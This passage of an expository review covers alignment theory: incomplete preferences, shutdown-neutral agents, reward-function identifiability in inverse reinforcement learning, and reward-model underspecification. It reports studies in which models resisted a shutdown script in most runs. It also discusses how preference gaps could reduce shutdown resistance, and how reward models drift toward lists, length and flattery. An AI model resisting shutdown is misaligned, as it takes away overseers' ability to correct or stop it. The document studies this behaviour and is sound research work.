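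But Thornley's reply doesn't fully restore the gaps, because each of the three remaining plans matches a complete ordering of the toppings. Accepting both trades matches the ordering in the agreement, accepting only the anchovy trade matches David's, and accepting only the pepperoni trade matches John's. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected that Petersen's approach still fills in the gaps, but does so at the start.

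The agent still has no preference between the plans, so its preferences don't determine which one it adopts. Slightly improving one plan need not make the agent prefer it. But once the agent has adopted a plan, an observer who sees it carry out only that plan can't distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences.

### Agents that don't resist shutdown

Gaps in an AI system's preferences could be useful for safety. A system that prefers to keep running because it can then achieve more of its goals has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley proposes to remove that reason by training systems to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such a system would care how much it achieved in a ten-hour run or in a hundred-hour run, but it would have no preference between running for ten hours and running for a hundred.

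If the system were indifferent between the two lengths, a small bonus in the longer history would give it a reason to resist shutdown. With a preferential gap between them, it could still lack a preference after the bonus was added. But if the system later completed its preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell predict, it might rank longer histories higher.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by Thornley that motivates the proposal. The theorem concerns an agent that can try to prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to get after a press. An agent with a gap between these two prospects has neither preference, so the theorem doesn't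 apply to it.

Thorstad accepts five of the theorem's six assumptions for the sake of argument, including transitivity and the use of foresight. He questions whether the sixth holds once people can ask an agent to shut down. Under that assumption, the agent cares only about what happens, not about whether it tampered with the button to bring it about. But an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes might distinguish between tampering after a request and complying with it. A request also suggests that continuing could do serious harm, so even an agent that cares only about results might prefer to shut down.

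He compares this to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. In the same way, an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A request can make a large difference, but the Grok 4 result shows that we can't rely on it. The experiment also involved a single harmless task, so it is weak evidence of how a system would respond with much more at stake.

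Thorstad's other objection concerns what the gaps cost. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button lengthened the game. A gap by itself would allow an agent to choose the longer game every time, so training also encouraged the agents to vary the length. Two measures track the results:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E(C \mid l)}{E^*(C \mid l)}$$

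Here *P(l)* is the chance that the agent's policy produces a game of length *l*, *E(C | l)* is the average number of coins it collects in games of that length, and *E\*(C | l)* is the highest average any policy could achieve in them. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent produces each half the time and 0 if it always produces the same one. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

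Thorstad points out that an agent can score high on usefulness and still lose a lot compared with an ordinary agent. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An agent that chooses each game half the time and collects every coin in it gets the maximum score for neutrality and usefulness, but it averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game and get 100.

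The loss arises only when an agent's actions affect how long it runs, which is when the proposal is supposed to make a difference. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the system would be to resist shutdown without the gaps in its preferences. If Thorstad is right that requests can change what a system prefers, there may be ways to get the same protection with a smaller loss.

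Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. They argue that no amount of success at the task should justify evading a shutdown instruction. They therefore use *lexicographic* utilities, the arrangement from the previous section in which a second score only breaks ties in the first. The first score is for respecting the instruction and the second is for the task.

Absolute priority can hurt task performance when the system is uncertain. If one plan has even a slightly lower chance of violating a shutdown instruction than another, the system must choose it, however much worse it is for the task. A system might spend all its time checking that it hadn't missed an instruction. Designers could avoid this by having the system ignore very small differences in risk, but then they would have to decide where to set the threshold.

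### Values without a common scale

Human values may also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. On their account, people construct preferences from their values, some of which may be *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common scale. Sartre's young man values both his mother and his country, but those values need not determine how to trade one off against the other.

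If that's right, a reward model can fit his eventual choice and still misrepresent his values. It has to score both options, and the difference between the scores implies a trade-off he may never have accepted. More feedback may not solve the problem, because he might construct a different preference if someone asked him another way.

Part of this evidence is compatible with complete preferences. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum in advance. People can likewise have a preference between options they have never thought about. On this view, people who construct preferences on the spot may still have complete preferences. But they must be able to rank every pair, and if the ranking depends on how someone asks, their preferences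 aren't stable.

A stronger reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues starts from the fact that a system has to act. Suppose an AI system helps to choose treatments for two patients with similar circumstances and wishes, and it treats length of life and comfort as incomparable. For the first patient, it gives up a month of comfort for an extra week of life. For the second, it gives up a month of life for an extra week of comfort. Together, the patients end up with about three weeks less life and three weeks less comfort than if the system had made neither trade. As in the pizza example, choices that seem acceptable one at a time can add up to a loss by every standard the system uses. To avoid this, the system needs to trade life against comfort at a reasonably consistent rate.

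Many different trade-offs would avoid the loss, so the need for consistency doesn't show which one is right, or that the patients already had one in mind. We might reasonably require a system's overall plan to be consistent without claiming that the people it learned from have complete preferences. The system could also keep a set of utility functions, act on its own when they agree, and ask the patient when they don't.

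## Can behaviour or feedback pin down a single reward function?

Even if people have complete and consistent preferences, a learner may be unable to work out what those preferences are. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalised the problem in 2000, they recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives two simple examples. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits anything an agent might do. A reward function that rewards only the actions the agent took also fits.

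Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour gives no evidence that this function is the right one. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because even an observer who knew its policy perfectly would have to choose among the reward functions that fit that policy.

### Reward functions that fit the same data

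*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward function into the data it would produce. A learner can't tell two reward functions *R₁* and *R₂* apart if *f(R₁) = f(R₂)*. An *invariance* is a change to the reward function that leaves the data the same. The paper assumes unlimited data, so any ambiguity that remains can't be due to a small sample.

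Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If all the reward functions that fit lead to the same policy, a learner that is only used to find a good policy can pick any of them.

One invariance is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and arrives in situation *s′*, and *γ* is the discount factor. The *potential* Φ can give each situation any number, except that it must be zero where the interaction ends. The agent gains a situation's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, one step later, and discounting makes the two cancel exactly. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, and the agent's actions can't change that.

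Suppose an agent in a hall can either take a reward of 6 and stop, or walk through the kitchen to the garden. The reward for its first move counts in full, and the reward for its second is discounted once. Giving the kitchen a potential of 5 has this effect:

| Reward function | Entering the kitchen | Entering the garden | Total at *γ* = 0.9 | Total at *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
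| Shaped | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 9 under both reward functions, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it likes the kitchen. At 0.5, taking the 6 is better under the original reward function, but the walk is better under the shaped one. A learner that inferred the wrong reward function would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly until the discount factor changed.

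The other main invariance is *redistribution* across successor states, the situations that an action can lead to. If an action has several possible results, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R'(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s')]$$

### The café that changes its menu

Two reward functions can predict the same choices in one situation and different choices in another. For example, a diner might choose a café that serves soup or curry with equal chance over another café where a meal is worth 1. Soup might be worth 0 to the diner and curry 4, or each might be worth 2. A meal at the first café is worth 2 on average either way, so both reward functions predict the same choice. If that café stopped serving curry, the first reward function would predict that the diner switches to the other café, and the second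 that the diner stays.

| Reward for soup, curry | Café's value before | Café's value after | Best choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | The other café |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | The same café |

A learner that had watched the diner only before the change would have no way of knowing which café to recommend.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Suppose a learner knows only how an agent behaves in one environment, and some actions have different consequences in a second environment. Then for any expected rewards we assign to those actions in the second environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the data from the first.

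This holds however small the difference between the environments, but a small difference requires extreme rewards. If the chance of soup rises only from 50% to 51%, rewards of −100 for soup and 104 for curry still average 2 before the change and about 0 after it. If we know that every meal is worth between 0 and 4, the café's new value must lie between 1.96 and 2.04. I therefore find the result more worrying for large changes, because ordinary rewards are enough to produce it.

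The learner could avoid redistribution by assuming that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. The café would then be worth 2 whatever it served. But that assumption rules out the possibility that the diner goes there for the curry.

### What behaviour and comparisons leave open

The ambiguity is greatest when the agent always acts optimally. We can give each situation any value we like, then set the rewards for the best actions so that taking them yields those values. The other actions can have any rewards that, added to the discounted value of the situations they lead to, leave them worth less than the best actions. All the resulting reward functions have the same optimal policies, so optimal behaviour can't distinguish them.

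Mistakes provide more information. A common model of a *noisily rational* agent gives each action the probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where *Q(s,a)* is the expected total reward from taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards. A larger *β* means fewer mistakes. In the hall, with *β* equal to 1, the agent chooses the walk about 95% of the time, because it is worth 3 more than the alternative. If the alternative were worth 8.9, the agent would choose the walk only about 52% of the time. An agent that never made mistakes would always choose the walk in both cases.

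Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined about the reward function, even if the data were unlimited. In every row, the rewards for steps that can never occur are also undetermined.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour, with *β* known | Potential shaping and redistribution |
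| Noisy comparisons of whole histories, with *β* known | Potential shaping that adds one constant to every history's total |
| Error-free comparisons of whole histories | The same constant, positive rescaling, and sometimes more |
| Preferences over lotteries on histories | The same constant and positive rescaling |

The last row is the von Neumann–Morgenstern result again, with histories as the outcomes. Error-free comparisons give only a ranking, so they may not determine how far apart the outcomes are in value, which matters for choices between gambles. Noisy comparisons do determine this, but only if people's errors follow the assumed formula.

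Comparisons can also settle the café case. If *β* is 1 and we ask the diner to choose between a soup meal and a curry meal, rewards of 0 and 4 predict curry about 98% of the time, while rewards of 2 and 2 predict an even split. Asking people about particular results can therefore distinguish reward functions that we couldn't tell apart by watching them choose between cafés, however many choices we saw.

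### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Let *r(x,y)* be the score that a reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant *c(x)* for each prompt also leaves them unchanged. So if two answers to one prompt score 1 and 0, and two answers to another score 11 and 10, we can't conclude that people like the second pair more.

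This ambiguity doesn't affect the policy that is optimal under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, that policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where *π₀* is the starting model and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, we define

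$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

If we substitute this into the quantity we are maximising, the terms in *π₀* cancel and leave

$$\lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

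The first term doesn't depend on *π*. The second is *λ* times the divergence from *π\**, so the only optimal policy is *π\** itself.

Adding *c(x)* to every score multiplies both the numerator of *π\** and *Z(x)* by *e^(c(x)/λ)*, so *π\** stays the same. For example, if *λ* is 1 and the starting model gives two answers equal probability, scores of 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of about 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 11 and 10.

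The rearranged formula also shows why direct preference optimisation (DPO) can work without a separate reward model. The term *λ* log *Z(x)* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers, leaving only the log ratio that DPO uses as its score.

The optimal policy can therefore be unique even when the reward model is not, but that policy depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving *λ*. The scale reflects how consistently people choose. If tired raters choose more erratically, the fitted scores move closer together and the optimal policy stays nearer to the starting model, even though nobody's values have changed.

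The constants can also matter if the model influences which prompts it receives. In a conversation, its answer affects what the user writes next. If training adds up scores over several turns, a constant of 10 on one possible follow-up and 0 on another would encourage the model to steer users toward the first, even if the comparisons did not support this. A reward model's constants may depend on chance details of the training run.

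### Learning from more than one environment

Cao and colleagues describe exactly what one policy leaves undetermined. They assume an agent that maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus, of strength *α*, for varying its actions. A reward function fits its policy *π* if and only if it has the form

$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

for some function *V*. This function gives the value of being in each situation, and any choice of it works. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy provides only 30 independent probabilities, since the four in each situation must add up to one. The other ten numbers are the values of *V*.

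If we set *V* to zero everywhere, the agent cares only about the present and gets the most reward from whatever it does most often. Other choices of *V* describe an agent that accepts unpleasant actions for a better future. We can't tell which description is right from behaviour in one environment.

Behaviour in two environments can sometimes pin down a single reward function. In the hall, the original and shaped reward functions both predict that a noisily rational agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will choose the walk 95% of the time. But if we also watch an agent with the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.8, the predictions differ. Under the original reward function, the walk is worth 8, so this agent should choose it about 88% of the time. Under the shaped one, the walk is worth 8.5, so the agent should choose it about 92% of the time.

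Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward function are enough to identify it up to a constant, if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. The condition concerns changes *w* and *w̃* to the values in the two environments. Recovery requires that whenever

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s')]$$

for every situation and action, at least one of *w* and *w̃* is the same in all situations. Otherwise, the same change to the reward function could go unnoticed in both environments.

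Two different discount factors don't always meet this condition. If actions don't affect which situation comes next, an agent has no reason to weigh the present against the future, so its discount factor doesn't affect its choices. Watching a second agent with a different discount factor then provides no new information about the reward function.

Observing an agent as a deadline approaches can sometimes replace observing it in a second environment. The agent has less future to plan for as the deadline gets closer, so its choices can change even if its reward function doesn't. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can use these changes to identify the reward function up to a constant, if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects and the observer knows the reward for the final state.

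Their theorem assumes that an action earns the same reward in a given situation in both environments, so it doesn't cover the café, where the same choice leads to different meals. There, we could simply watch whether the diner kept coming after the menu changed.

These results are harder to apply to people than to AI systems. We can't adjust a person's discount factor, and to use two people we would have to know already that they wanted the same things. Researchers can test copies of one trained system in as many environments as they like, but they still need to know how the system chooses its actions, including how it discounts the future.

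### When the model of the agent is wrong

A small mistake about the discount factor can ruin the recovery. Suppose we know that the alternative in the hall is worth 6, but not the rewards for entering the kitchen (*k*) and the garden (*g*). From how often the two agents choose the walk, we work out that it is worth 9 to one and 8 to the other. If we know that their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, we can solve

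$$k + 0.9g = 9, \qquad k + 0.8g = 8$$

and find the correct rewards, 0 for the kitchen and 10 for the garden. If we think the second agent's discount factor is 0.85, the same observations give −9 for the kitchen and 20 for the garden. We would conclude that the agents hated the kitchen.

The error is so large because the two equations are nearly the same. Cao and colleagues similarly warn about errors in the estimated policies, which are unavoidable with limited data. Such errors matter less as the environments differ more.

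In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how wrong a learner's model of behaviour can be before it infers the wrong reward function. They prove that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can infer the wrong reward function if behaviour departs from that assumption at all. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will still find the right optimal policy if people's errors follow some other pattern, as long as people take each action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank every policy correctly, it can be wrong only about *β*, the parameter that sets how noisy people's choices are.

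Skalse and Abate measure the error in a reward function on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies correctly, to 1. If either learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true if it is wrong about the consequences of actions.

These guarantees concern the worst case over all possible reward functions, so they don't show that a typical inference would go this badly. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that even tiny differences in behaviour can lead to very different inferred rewards. Its proof uses agents that are almost indifferent between everything, and such agents may be rare.

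People also depart from these models systematically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers *hyperbolic* discounting, which fits people's choices better than a constant discount factor. In its example, a reward *t* steps away is divided by 1 + *t*. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0.

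Before buying the membership, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. After buying it, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. If they didn't foresee this, they pay for a membership and never use it.

An observer who assumed a constant discount factor, and knew that going home was worth 0, would have to conclude that the person enjoyed buying memberships. A better model of discounting would avoid this mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents without a constant discount factor, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. It is also unclear which policy would be correct, since the person's earlier and later preferences disagree about whether to exercise. People who are still learning what they like don't fit any of these models.

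### Telling goals from mistakes

So far, the learner has assumed a rough model of how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider a learner that has to infer this model as well. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair *(p, R)* fits an observed policy *π* if *p(R) = π*.

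For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof is very short, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy. For example, three different pairs explain why someone always drinks tea instead of coffee:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
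| Choose the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Choose tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The person may like tea, may dislike it and always act against their own preferences, or may not care. Adding environments helped Cao and colleagues, but it doesn't help here, because some planner (a rule for turning preferences into actions) can match whatever the person does in each one.

An AI assistant that tried to help this person could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that policy very bad. Under that reward function, the policy falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

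When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems simpler to suppose that people who drink tea like tea. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest such pair. Short programs can also turn the policy into each kind of explanation in the table. One explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and pairs this with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. Another reverses both that reward and that planner, and a third has a planner that returns the policy whatever the reward. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation.

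The same reasoning applies to the true explanation, whatever it is. If a person has reward function *R* and planner *p*, we can reverse the sign of *R* and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is identical, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the person wants something or its opposite.

An explanation with a slightly longer program could still be much less likely. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed explanation would be shorter. Choosing a language in which programs for rational planners are short would amount to assuming that people are rational.

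Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the three trivial ones, which would mean that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. They have no proof, but they point out how much detail an accurate account of human bias would need. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce all of this detail, whereas the trivial explanations can simply copy the behaviour.

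Simplicity fails even if the conjecture is false, because the true explanation would at best tie with the others.

### Which assumptions could decide

A learner therefore needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone can't justify. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the self-defeating tea drinker and the indifferent one, and Skalse and Abate's results show that it can be enough to find the right optimal policy. But it would give the wrong answer in the gym membership example, where the person reliably chooses to go home.

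We could instead start by assuming a few rewards that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that people dislike being burned. If someone avoids hot stoves, we can reject the idea that they always choose what they like least. But they might still be rational about stoves and self-defeating about drinks, so we also have to assume that their planner works much the same way across subjects. I think the inference depends mostly on this second assumption, and it is only partly true, as the difference between chocolate and wine shows.

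We can also learn people's biases from tasks where we already know the goal. If we pay people to win a game, we can see how their play falls short and correct for similar errors elsewhere. This assumes that they cared about the payment and make the same kinds of mistakes when they choose a career or a doctor. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

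A learner could also try to adopt the assumptions people use to judge each other. We routinely recognise when someone has made a mistake, and often agree about it, so we must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate the independence condition. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

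Asking people to compare answers doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Raters who always marked the answer they liked less would produce the same data as raters with the opposite preferences who marked the one they liked more. We can safely dismiss this possibility for raters in general, because we know what they were told to do and have little reason to think they did the reverse. It is harder to dismiss the narrower possibility that raters mark a confident or flattering answer when a more accurate one would be better for them. The comparisons alone can't show whether those raters value flattery or are making a mistake.

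## Do two training runs on the same data produce the same preferences?

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons, pass the same tests, and still prefer different answers to a new prompt. Suppose one answer in every training comparison is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and people choose it nine times out of ten. A reward model that adds *a* times an answer's accuracy to *b* times its length fits these choices whenever *a* + *b* is about 2.2. If a new prompt has a short, accurate answer and another that is one unit longer but one unit less accurate, the model prefers the accurate answer when *a* is larger than *b* and the longer one when *b* is larger.

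| Weight on accuracy (*a*) | Weight on length (*b*) | Chance of the usual choice in training | Chance of the accurate answer on the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

A few comparisons between short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones would determine the weights on length and accuracy. This problem therefore differs from the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. But a real network responds to far more than two features, and no data set separates them all.

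D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so we would expect every training run to learn to use it. Runs of an underspecified process fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, even between runs that differed only in their *random seed*. The seed is the number that starts a computer's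 random number generator, and it typically determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

### Reward models from different seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different seeds. From each copy they trained five reward models, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task. They did this at three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

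The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on comparisons they had not seen in training. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on answers from a chat assistant, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Two models choosing at random would differ about 94% of the time.

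Disagreement about the best of 16 answers needn't mean much if several are nearly as good as each other. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also checked how the other reward models scored each model's favourite. The scores were lower, which we should expect even from small random errors, because the answer with the highest score has often benefited from a lucky error. But reward models from the same pretraining run scored the favourite higher than those from other pretraining runs did. They must have shared some of its errors. (Each pretraining seed also drew a different sample of text, so the differences don't all come from the initial weights.)

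As a language model was trained by reinforcement learning on one reward model's scores, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its answers, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The language model was moving toward answers unlike those in the comparison data, which did less to determine how such answers were scored.

These models are small and old by current standards, but a similar pattern appears in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). Five reward models that differed only in their seed varied by about 0.011 in their overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, but by 0.072 in one category. The paper attributes this larger variation to difficulty with subtle preferences. An average over many easy comparisons can hide such variation.

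Comparing raw scores can exaggerate how much preferences differ between training runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models were trained from the same base model on the same data, and the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. But some of that variance may come from constants added to the scores of every answer to a prompt, which don't affect preferences.

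### What averaging can and can't fix

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose the errors of *n* reward models each have variance *σ²*, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the error in their average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five models with a correlation of 0.2 leaves 36% of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.6, it leaves 68%, and even an unlimited number of models would leave 60%. So an *ensemble*, a group of models whose scores developers combine, works better when its members are less correlated.

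Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this. They used their largest reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary summary from the starting model. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, those picked by an ensemble of five from the same pretraining run won 87.3%, and those picked by an ensemble from five pretraining runs won 90%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could have shared the ensembles' errors, but the ensembles' picks also did better when a separate language model, PaLM 2, judged them.

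Even in the more varied ensembles, the members had errors in common. In the training comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chat answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's scores, about half of the language model's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five members when each was used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids the risk of getting them wrong.

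Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. If so, their agreement there is poor evidence that a score is right.

### Why strong preferences make other predictions fragile

The Bradley–Terry formula can turn a tiny difference between two training runs into a large one. Let *p* be the chance that people choose A over B, *q* the chance that they choose B over C, and *P* the chance that they choose A over C. Under the formula, the odds of choosing one answer over another are *e* raised to the difference between their scores. The difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so the odds multiply:

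$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, the odds are 99 and 1/99. Their product is 1, so *P* is 0.50. If *p* rises to 0.999, its odds become 999 and the product becomes about 10.1, so *P* rises to about 0.91.

To find the general rule, we take logarithms of both sides and differentiate with respect to *p*, holding *q* fixed:

$$\frac{dP}{dp} = \frac{P(1-P)}{p(1-p)}$$

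| A over B (*p*) | B over C (*q*) | A over C (*P*) | Change in *P* per unit change in *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* and prove that the sensitivity has no upper limit. Strong preferences aren't enough to cause high sensitivity, as the last row shows; they also have to pull in opposite directions. This happens whenever A and C are both much better than B and nobody has compared A with C, which must be common when some answers are terrible.

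Feedback from comparisons poorly distinguishes a 99% chance of winning from a 99.9% chance. An answer with a 99% chance of winning each comparison has a 37% chance of winning a hundred in a row. If it wins them all, no finite score gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the observed choices more probable. The gap a reward model learns then depends on when training stops and on any limit its designers put on the scores. Two runs could learn different gaps, agree almost perfectly about the training comparisons, and make opposite predictions when comparing A with C.

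Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in a language model, Llama 3 8B, which they trained with DPO on invented comparisons between a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no comparison paired the first with the third. They varied how often the second beat the third, trained on each data set with three seeds, and asked each model 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third. Modest changes in how often the second beat the third took the models from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it. But some of the large changes occurred where the formula predicts little sensitivity, so it explains only part of the result.

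They recommend asking people to rank three or more answers at once, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive. That doesn't make predictions about pairs any safer, since the same scores imply the same chance of choosing A over C either way. A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons between A and C.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so two developers who use the same comparisons may start from different base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the choice of base model affects the reward model's values.

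Christian and colleagues took ten leading public reward models, each built on a model from Google's Gemma family or Meta's Llama family. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts. Half the prompts were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. To turn the scores into a measure of values, they used a list of 263 words that psychologists had classified as *agency* words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), or *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

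When ranking answers for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and both reversed for the worst thing. The Gemma-based models' top ten answers for the greatest thing contained an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. Both groups therefore favoured communion at the top of the list, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly.

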